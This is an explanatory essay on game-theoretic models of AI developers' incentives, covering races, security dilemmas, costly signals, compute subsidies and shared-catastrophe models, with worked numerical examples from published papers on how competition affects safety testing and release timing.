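# Predicting AI developers' release and safety choices from their incentives: races, security dilemmas, price competition and commons problems

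## Payoffs, equilibria and what counts as a prediction

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use it to analyse price wars and auctions, and political scientists use it for arms races. Over the past decade researchers have also applied it to AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train and release advanced AI models. Much of this work stems from the worry that competition pushes developers to release models sooner, and with less safety work, than they would like. OpenAI conceded in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to under-invest in safety.

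Suppose a developer has said publicly that it puts safety first. Its newest model still needs several weeks of safety tests, and a rival is about to release a comparable one. To predict whether the developer will finish the tests, an observer can rely on what the company has said, or work out what it stands to gain and lose by waiting and assume it will choose whichever option benefits it more. Game theory is a careful way of doing the latter. Whether it forecasts better than the company's own words is an empirical question, and nobody can settle it unless the theorist commits to a forecast first.

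### One game and three sets of payoffs

The players are two developers, A and B. Each can be careful (finish the tests) or hasty (release now). A payoff is a single number for everything a player gains and loses in an outcome, including revenue, reputation, legal risk and whatever its owners and staff care about besides money. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
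|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A developer that rushes alone takes customers from its careful rival and gets a payoff of 4, while the rival gets 1. If both rush, neither gains a lead and both sell a riskier product.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. Rushing is A's best response either way, so it is a dominant choice, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. In this game's only equilibrium, both developers rush and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had been careful, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The forecast is that the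 developer in the example will skip the tests, whatever it has promised and even if it sincerely wishes that everybody would finish them.

The payoff for rushing alone could fall from 4 to 2.5 if customers distrust untested models or courts make developers pay for harm. If the other payoffs stay the same, being careful against a careful rival now brings 3 and rushing brings 2.5. Against a hasty rival, rushing is still better, because it brings 2 and being careful brings 1. The game then has two equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both are hasty. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. What a developer does depends on what it expects of the other, and the discussion of the security dilemma covers how confident it has to be.

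If we restore the 4 and instead lower the payoff for joint haste from 2 to 0, as if two rushed releases made a serious accident likely, the game becomes chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. A developer now does better by being careful against a hasty rival, getting 1 rather than 0, but still does better by rushing against a careful one. In two of the game's equilibria, one developer rushes and the other waits, but the payoffs don't determine which one rushes. In the third, each rushes with probability one half, so both rush a quarter of the time.

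So changing a single payoff is enough to change the forecast from certain haste to an outcome that depends on trust, or to one in which one player gives way. Nobody observes these payoffs directly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the type of game depends on them. It models two countries, but the algebra also applies to companies. Let W be the payoff to whoever first builds AI that can replace human thought in most work, L the payoff to the other side, and x the chance (below one half) that a careful player still wins against a hasty one. If either player rushes, both bear an expected cost c from accidents, misuse or conflict. Rushing alone raises a player's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(W − L). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds c and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

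With W = 10, L = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain from rushing alone is 2. Two analysts who agree about everything else will therefore make different forecasts if one puts the expected damage at 1 and the other at 3. The first will predict a race, and the second will think that mutual restraint can last. Chicken hardly arises in this model, because one player rushing already exposes both to the full damage, so the second loses nothing more by rushing too. Chicken would return if the danger grew with each player that rushed, and Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change the game.

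Even when an experimenter sets the rewards, players may act on different payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point to experiments in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes treat it as a coordination game, apparently because they like to return cooperation. Companies may have such motives too. When Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat AI companies as driven by profit alone, they call this a worst case that they do not find plausible, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

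Repetition also changes the forecast, because developers release models again and again. Suppose the first game is repeated with no known last round, and each developer stays careful until the other rushes, then rushes in every round after that. A developer that rushes now gets 4 in this round and 2 in every later one, while a developer that stays careful gets 3 in every round. Staying careful is the better choice if a developer values the next round more than half as much as the present one. This is why Askell and colleagues think that one-shot tables tend to give pessimistic forecasts. But the threat works only if developers can see each other cutting corners, and only if there is a next round. If the final round is known, neither developer has a reason to be careful in it, because no punishment can follow, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Abraham and colleagues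 stress that a breakthrough that ended the contest for good would also remove the later rounds in which a developer could punish a rival.

### Promises and costly signals

The payoffs can help us judge how much to trust the developer's promise in the example. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin argue that such talk is sometimes informative but does not reliably lead to a good outcome. They apply two tests to a statement of intent. It is self-committing if the speaker has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

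In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise "we will finish our tests" fails both. The speaker gains by rushing whether or not the rival believes the promise, and wants the rival to be careful in any case. In the stag hunt, the promise passes the first test but fails the second, because a developer that secretly plans to rush would make the same promise, since it gets 2.5 if its rival stays careful and 2 if it does not. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise conveys no information. Farrell and Rabin suspected that it would still help a good deal. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) tested this experimentally and found that players coordinated impressively well when senders chose their message before their action. In chicken, a promise of caution hurts the company that makes it, since the rival's best response is to rush. The company gains instead by announcing that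 it will release on a fixed date no matter what.

The payoffs therefore help show how much weight to give a company's statements, so the two are not entirely competing sources of evidence. The same statement from the same company deserves little weight in the first game and a fair amount in the second.

Statements carry more information when they cost something. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines costly signals in a 2023 brief on AI as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. The price can take four forms:

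- **Tying hands:** the sender commits itself in public and pays if it breaks its word.
- **Sunk costs:** it pays at the start, for instance by building a testing facility.
- **Installment costs:** it goes on paying later, for instance for continued verification of its systems.
- **Reducible costs:** it pays at the start and can earn the money back depending on how it behaves, as with research into models whose workings people can interpret.

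Tying hands is the form that most clearly changes the game. Suppose both developers make a safety promise, and breaking it lowers a developer's payoff by 1.5 through lost customers and staff, but an escape clause waives this penalty if the rival has broken its own promise. Rushing alone now yields 2.5 instead of 4, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into exactly the stag hunt above. The escape clause can matter as much as the promise, because without it, rushing against a rival that also rushes yields 0.5, less than the 1 for staying careful, and careful becomes the dominant choice.

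The penalty also has to grow with the gain from rushing. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they find two weaknesses in costly signals. The first is a shift in power, where a cost that looks large today may be trivial beside what the sender can gain later. In the example, a penalty of 1.5 no longer deters rushing once rushing alone is worth 10. The second is a shift in type, where the people in charge change or change their minds. Both problems seem to apply to companies at least as much as to states, because the value of a lead in AI can grow quickly and executives often move.

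Interpreting a signal is harder than classifying it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without performing the action behind it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous to release widely and gave access to selected partners so that defenders could get ahead. Writing a long document costs much less than giving up the revenue from a general release, so withholding the model is the stronger signal. How strong it is depends on how much the company gave up, which outsiders cannot see. A developer short of computing capacity, or afraid of lawsuits,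 might have given up little by withholding the model.

### Predictions that can fail

Exact equilibrium forecasts do badly even when the payoffs are known. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 decisions by 4,900 people in 2,416 different two-by-two games. They scored each theory on a scale from 0, for random guessing, to 100, for a neural network trained on the same decisions. Nash equilibrium scored 22. Another model scored 82 by assuming that people are cautious, expect the other player to choose at random, and make more mistakes when their options are closer in value. Small changes to a game can also make an equilibrium forecast fail. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) describes an experiment by Goeree and Holt in which people played close to the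 equilibrium in ten games but not in ten slight variations of them.

The better model preserves the direction of the effect. In its simplest form, the probability of rushing is 1/(1 + e^(−ηd)), where d is the expected advantage of rushing and η measures how precisely people respond to it. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a developer that thinks its rival equally likely to rush or wait has an expected payoff of 3 from rushing and 2 from waiting, so d is 1. If η is also 1 and we leave out the players' dislike of risk, the developer rushes 73 per cent of the time. Raising the payoff for rushing alone from 4 to 6 increases that figure to 88 per cent. The Nash forecast is 100 per cent in both cases, so it gets the level wrong and misses the change. The experiment used individuals playing single rounds against strangers, whereas a company's board has more time, more advice and a history with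 its rivals. We can't tell from the experiment whether these differences bring companies closer to equilibrium play.

Models of AI competition are most useful for predicting directions of change. Askell and colleagues say they are analysing pessimistic scenarios, not offering predictions, but their argument implies that a developer has more reason to cooperate on safety when it trusts the others more to do so, gains more if everyone is careful, gains less from rushing alone, loses less from being careful alone, and when the outcome would be worse if everyone rushed. They expect a closer race, or a bigger difference between winning and losing, to make cooperation harder. The effect of more rivals is less obvious, and Han, Pereira and Lenaerts list it as a research question in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019).

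The claim that developers will respond to competition is too vague to be proved wrong. A testable version is that the front-runner will give outside testers less time when its lead shrinks from a year to a month. To test such a prediction, the analyst has to name the change in payoffs before looking at the developer's conduct. Otherwise the analyst can explain any delayed release by saying the developer valued caution, and any early one by saying it valued speed. The most informative cases are those in which a company says it will do one thing and its payoffs favor another. Such cases are rare and hard to interpret, because in this industry the number of rivals, the size of the prize and the law all tend to change at the same time.

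### The four models

Four models account for most of the forecasts. The race model starts from a choice, like the one Han and colleagues describe, about whether to follow safety precautions that cost more and slow a team down. The security dilemma comes from the study of arms races. As Abraham and colleagues summarise it, a country's efforts to protect itself threaten others who cannot tell defence from attack. In Bertrand competition, sellers of equivalent goods undercut one another until the price reaches marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. In commons problems, people overuse something they share. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) applies this idea to ethics guidelines, which everyone would like the others to follow.

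| Model | What drives behaviour | Prediction about release and safety | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | The first to arrive wins a prize, and safety work slows arrival. | Developers release earlier and do less safety work as the prize grows or the gap narrows. | Developers in a close race for a large prize keep up their safety work, though no law or penalty makes them. |
| Security dilemma | Each developer fears what a rival will do with a lead. | Developers speed up when they expect rivals to. They slow down once they can verify that rivals have slowed. | Developers keep rushing after good proof that their rivals have stopped. |
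| Bertrand competition | Buyers switch to the cheapest of several equivalent models. | Prices fall to marginal cost. Little money remains for safety work that buyers cannot see. | Prices stay well above marginal cost although several sellers offer equivalent models. |
| Commons problem | Each developer takes the full gain from a risk and bears part of the damage. | Each takes more risk than all would choose together. The excess grows with the number of developers. | Developers hold back as much as if they bore all the damage, without anyone enforcing it. |

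The models can overlap, and a hurried release on its own fits at least three of them. Verified restraint by a rival helps distinguish a security dilemma from a race, because it should reassure a developer that acts out of fear, while one that wants the prize would see a chance to get ahead. The calls for a slowdown in 2026 are relevant to that distinction. The Bertrand model of price competition is the easiest of the four to check because prices are easier to observe than motives, but it predicts the least about safety.

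## Race models: how a prize for arriving first reduces safety

Economists first modelled races for a single prize in order to study patents. In the models that Glenn Loury published in 1979 and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1980, companies choose how much to spend on research. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the first company to succeed gets the patent while the others get nothing. Loury found that extra competitors bring the discovery forward even though each company spends less. The harm from a patent race is mostly wasted money, since several companies pay for research that only one can profit from. Models of AI races also have a prize for finishing first, but in them a developer can also finish sooner by skipping safety work, and what it builds may then cause a disaster.

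### How a team picks its safety level

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by giving up the same amount of safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

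A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When µ is large, the capability gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by skimping on safety.

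If two teams have full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1.5, and neither knows how capable either team is, both choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which here equals s, so the team gains about 0.0067 × s. It also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. At complete safety (s = 1), the gain of 0.0067 exceeds this loss, so each team has a reason to lower its safety. At s = 0.75, the gain is also 0.005, and neither team has a reason to go further. The equilibrium safety level is 0.75, and the race ends in disaster one time in four. The general formula for n teams is s = µ/(en), with a maximum of 1.

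A team that knows its own capability x, but not its rivals', chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. When the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e. To stay within that limit, a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

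With µ = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In this model, lower enmity and a larger µ always reduce the risk. Extra teams increase it when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when every team knows all of them. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. For example, with enmity at 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

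Complete ignorance is always the safest condition, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. They thought this condition described AI research in 2013 fairly well, since people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers today can compare their models with one another's, so the safest column of the table probably doesn't apply to them. Which of the other two columns is worse depends on enmity, as the third row shows.

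The effect of revealing capabilities also depends on how surely the best performer wins. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and finds that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. A 2022 draft of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, simulates a race with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44. Openness was more dangerous than secrecy only when a parameter for decisiveness exceeded about 6. At that value, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, compared with 100 per cent in *Racing to the Precipice*. The draft suggests that a race is more decisive if progress comes mainly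 from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if researchers are still unsure which methods will work. Predicting that published test scores will make developers more reckless therefore also requires an assumption about how AI progress happens.

### Near and distant finishing lines

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds and lets developers react to each other. The prize at the finish is B, and a careful developer needs W rounds to get there. Until then, the developers share a market worth b per round, in proportion to their speed. Safety work costs c per round. A developer that skips it avoids this cost and moves s times as fast, but in each round there is a probability p_fo that somebody exposes it and it earns nothing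 for that round. There is also a probability p_r that a disaster wipes out everything it has gained.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers, each following one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's previous move. Less successful developers tend to imitate more successful ones and occasionally try a strategy at random, and no developer calculates a best response. The model's forecast is the share of time each strategy prevails.

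Suppose the finish is near, so that the prize is much larger than the income from each round. The payoffs below are averages per round, in units of B/W, for an unsafe developer that is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one.

| | Disaster risk of 50% | Disaster risk of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe, each gets | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe against safe, unsafe one gets | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Safe against unsafe, safe one gets | 0 | 0 |
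| Both unsafe, each gets | 0.375 | 0.19 |

At a risk of 50 per cent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 75 per cent it is a stag hunt, because a developer facing a safe rival now does better by being safe too. But a developer that thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe still expects more from being unsafe (0.28) than from being safe (0.25), and in the simulation the unsafe strategy prevailed 81 per cent of the time. The safe strategies spread only when the risk, p_r, exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 per cent here. Yet two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones once p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers that copy successful strategies end up worse off than if all had been safe.

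When the risk of disaster from unsafe development is below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues regard haste as the better collective outcome and warn against over-regulation. But they count only the developers' payoffs. In their model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings but does not harm the public. Counting any harm to outsiders would lower the 33 per cent threshold.

If the finish is very distant, the prize adds little to the payoff per round, so market income determines which strategy does better. A conditionally safe developer loses ground to an unsafe rival only in the first round, after which it matches the rival's speed, but in a short race that one round can be enough to lose it the prize. For the distant race, with b = 4, c = 1, the same speed advantage and no monitoring, the paper's formulas imply that the conditionally safe strategy beats the unsafe one once the disaster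 risk exceeds 25 per cent, while an unconditionally safe strategy does so only above 64 per cent. In simulations of the distant race with a risk of 75 per cent, the unsafe strategy's share fell to between 13 and 20 per cent.

So the forecast for a developer can reverse just because the developer changes its estimate of how far away the finish is. Han and colleagues infer that announcing the imminent arrival of human-level AI might in itself make developers less careful. This implies a falsifiable prediction that if a developer shortens its internal timeline, it will cut safety work, even if its rivals and its market stay the same. The prediction is hard to test because outsiders mostly see public timelines, which also serve to attract investors.

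More rivals make caution harder to sustain near the finish. For N developers the condition becomes p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With five developers and the same speed advantage, the safe strategies spread only if the disaster risk exceeds 94 per cent, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the careful ones. The biggest doubt about applying these results to frontier AI concerns the assumption that developers copy whoever did well last time. A handful of companies, each with a board and a strategy department, do not obviously behave like a population of 100 imitators. Experimenters have since had people play a version of the game.

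### Racing for a prize of negative value

In both models, the prize is worth having. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask what happens when it isn't. Their prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety work, which lowers the probability of a catastrophe but delays arrival.

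In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, they devote a larger share of it to speed rather than safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe once built. The industry has no more money or chips in total, so the extra danger comes only from the split. The model therefore differs from a common argument that competition is dangerous because it draws investment into AI.

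Achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for a company if the number of companies is below a critical level, and a negative one if it is above. Companies race even when the expected payoff is negative. According to Dziuda, in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), they do so because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

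In an invented example, five equal developers are racing. Success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every developer loses 30, whoever causes it. A company with no rivals would not proceed, because its expected payoff would be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2. A company whose four rivals will carry on regardless expects to lose 9 if it drops out. If it stays in, it faces the same expected loss but has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize worth 7 on average, so its expected payoff is −7.6. It therefore stays in, although it would much prefer that nobody raced, which would give it 0.

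The example assumes that one company's exit leaves the danger unchanged. If leaving cut the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 25 per cent, the company would lose 7.5 by leaving and 7.6 by staying, so leaving would be slightly better. A developer's choice therefore depends heavily on whether it believes that others would fully replace it. Executives make this convenient assumption when they say that somebody else will build AGI anyway.

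A company in this position has a good reason to ask for common rules, because it can't get the outcome it prefers by slowing down alone, but it can if a law slows everyone. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the Harris School article that such a request need not come from public spirit. It can be both sincere and self-interested, and a company that warns of catastrophe while spending billions on AGI isn't necessarily lying. But a company that merely wants to keep newcomers out would also ask for regulation, so the content of the rules it supports is better evidence of its motive than the request itself. A developer that wants everyone to slow down should accept limits that bind it as tightly as its rivals, including when it is in the lead. One that wants protection from competition should prefer requirements that it already meets and a start-up can't afford.

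In this model, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals' best response is to slow down too, and all of them may gain. In the game of chicken, by contrast, a promise of caution encourages the rival to rush. Observers can therefore compare the two models by watching how competitors react to a believable commitment.

Extra resources for each company always bring AGI forward. Whether they raise or lower the danger, given that somebody builds AGI, depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. According to the Harris School, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because companies can then do safety work while still racing. Dziuda concludes that policy should limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI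 and making private developers less hasty.

### When help for the laggard backfires

Governments and cloud companies can influence a race by changing the price of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how these price changes affect safety. In its model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so one with twice its rival's performance has a two-in-three chance.

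Performance is proportional to the compute used for it, raised to the power β. Safety is proportional to the compute used for safety, raised to the power α, divided by performance raised to the power θ. θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe. Safety is defined as the odds against a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80 per cent probability that the developer causes none.

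If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety changes by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5, this doubling improves the odds of a safe outcome by 41 per cent when θ = 0 and worsens them by 29 per cent when θ = 2. When developers are identical, cheaper compute therefore makes AI safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. Analysts who disagree about whether chip restrictions help or hurt safety may be assuming different values of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves with scale on certain tests, but say there is far less research on this than on performance.

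Suppose one developer is better than the other at turning compute into performance, and a government can halve the price of compute for one of them. Helping the weaker developer would keep the market competitive, but the effect on safety depends on how much harder powerful systems are to make safe. If safety requires little sacrifice in performance, both developers are willing to invest in it, and the weaker one may cut corners only if it falls too far behind. Helping it keep up can then make the race safer. If powerful systems are much harder to make safe, the same help makes the race more dangerous, because when the two are close, each gains more from a small improvement in performance and shifts compute away from safety. Subsidizing the leader is safer in that case, since a developer with a large lead can afford to be cautious. In the simulations, though, giving no subsidy was safest at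 the highest values of θ, where safety is hardest to maintain as performance rises.

A large enough subsidy to either developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because the other can no longer compete. This only works if the winner's reward does not grow with its performance. A developer that valued extra performance for its own sake would keep pursuing it even without a rival.

Subsidising the more careful developer may also be a mistake. Jensen and colleagues find that if one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, helping its competitor is better, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. But when the two differ only somewhat in how hard they think safety is, subsidising the more careful one often reduces safety. And if the careful developer would suffer more from a disaster, helping the other is better in many cases, because the careful one already compromises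 less under pressure. All these results come from a computer search for equilibria in selected cases, mostly with two developers. Jensen and colleagues describe them as robust observations, not strict mathematical results.

In some models, a wide gap between rivals can be more dangerous than a narrow one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when states use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off unless it catches up, so a narrowing gap raises the risk. In related work by the same three researchers, cited in the 2022 draft on information hazards, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A likely reason is that a country that regards its rival's victory as a catastrophe has little to lose by using an unsafe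 technology while it is behind.

### Is there only one winner?

Each of these models gives a special prize to the developer that arrives first, and critics have challenged that premise on several grounds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than advocates of racing think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A smaller prize weakens the prediction in all the models that developers will rush, because a developer loses less by finishing its safety tests if second place is also valuable.

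Developers could bring this about themselves by agreeing beforehand to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such an agreement to an earlier race model and finds that companies can gain by joining even when the race is well under way and everyone knows who is ahead. Sharing lowers what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity, because each developer now gains something if a rival wins. In the first numerical example above, halving enmity removed the danger when the teams had no information and cut it by more than a third when all information was public.

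Being first can even be a disadvantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can make companies deploy too early, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's deployment instead of experimenting themselves. Premature deployment is more likely when the companies' technologies are more alike. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from the observation that the standard financial theory of investment predicts delay under extreme uncertainty, but still derives a race between the United States and China under the assumption that the winner takes all.

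The usual defence of race models is that developers who believe in the prize will act as the models predict, whether or not the prize is real. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for treating the leading companies as broadly rational actors who think that winning the race to AGI amounts to deciding humanity's future. The US government's AI Action Plan similarly describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance", a line quoted in Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, in an article that disputes the idea of an AI race with China.

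This reply is fair, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because beliefs are harder to observe than market shares. The forecast stays testable only if somebody establishes what the developer believes before it acts, for instance from internal documents that come out in court. If the reply is right, developers should also slow down once they accept evidence that the prize is smaller.

Race models can predict more danger when they drop the assumption of a single winner. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can cause a disaster. The 2022 draft on information hazards lets the losers' systems cause harm too, and the danger generally rises as the losers' share of the responsibility grows. This is partly because losers tend to be the weaker developers, which cut more corners. Every developer also has less reason to be careful when its own care only partly protects it.

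### Does safety work slow a developer down?

The other shared premise is that more safety means slower development. In an early LessWrong discussion of *Racing to the Precipice*, titled *AI arms race*, one commenter objected to this, arguing that teams would need some safety just for their AI to be effective in the real world. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or negative θ. They give the example of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that performed well but was not safe.

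*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the same point about AI companies. Safety work is hard to separate from product improvements, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident. An assistant that deletes a customer's files, for example, is both unsafe and bad for business. The paper argues that competition doesn't encourage the same investment in preventing rare catastrophes, because customers can't tell whether a developer has done the necessary research, and the benefit may come long after the current race for market share. As evidence of neglect, it cites a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories show that some companies hurried, but not how much more time they would have taken without rivals.

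The race models therefore fit one part of safety much better than the rest. Under stronger competition, a developer might put more effort into reliability and less into tests for rare disasters, while its total spending on safety stayed the same or grew. A study that counted safety staff or publications could then find no effect of competition, even if the race models were right about the work that matters most for preventing a catastrophe. The fairest test of the models would look at safety work that delays a release and that customers don't notice.

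The models agree most about the effect of more rivals and least about the effect of better information.

| Change | Where the models agree | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| More rivals | Armstrong and colleagues, Han and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues all find more danger in most cases. | Armstrong and colleagues find less danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. |
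| Closer rivals | Armstrong and colleagues find more danger when capabilities are public, and Jensen and colleagues when powerful systems are much harder to make safe. | Jensen and colleagues find that a narrower gap can help when safety costs little performance. |
| More resources | Neither Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues nor Jensen and colleagues find that extra resources always increase the danger. | The effect depends on the number of companies for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and on how fast safety gets harder as performance grows for Jensen and colleagues. |
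| Better information | Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that complete ignorance is safest. | Armstrong and colleagues find openness worse than secrecy when enmity is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it can be better if luck plays a large enough part. |

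## Race models in which a disaster ruins every developer

A purely profit-seeking developer would have no reason to slow down to prevent a disaster that hurt only outsiders, but it might slow down to prevent one that also wiped out its own profits. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the leaders of American AI companies were coming to agree in July 2026 that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Whether a company can take that risk depends on what its rivals do next. In most of the race models so far, including that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers choose only once. If they can watch each other and change speed at any time, one developer slowing down may lead another to do the same.

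### When pacing pays better than racing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) at every moment. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. Safety, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do. There is no danger while the more capable developer is at or below the safety level. Once it is above that level, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard, λ, is the yearly rate at which this happens. It can grow with the distance above safety, but the arithmetic is simplest if it is constant.

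A developer with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at a rate of e^(αA − βB), so its own progress raises its profit and the rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the two start level with each other and with safety. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β a year until a disaster ends them. If both pace, they advance at speed g and stay exactly at the safety level, so their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but face no hazard. With a discount rate of r, a stream of profits that starts at 1 a year is worth:

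- **Racing:** 1/(r + λ − (α − β))
- **Pacing:** 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much if its denominator is no larger, or r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β). The discount rate r cancels, leaving λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. With α − β = 0.10 and g = 0.4, profits grow by 10 per cent a year in a race and 4 per cent under pacing, so pacing is at least as good once the hazard reaches 6 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 12 per cent, pacing is worth 12.5 times the current annual profit. Racing is worth 20 times that profit if the hazard is 3 per cent a year, and 8.3 times if it is 10 per cent.

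A hazard of 6 per cent a year means a 45 per cent chance of disaster within a decade. Developers in this example would knowingly race at any hazard below 6 per cent a year, because they stand to lose only future profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted the harm to everyone else.

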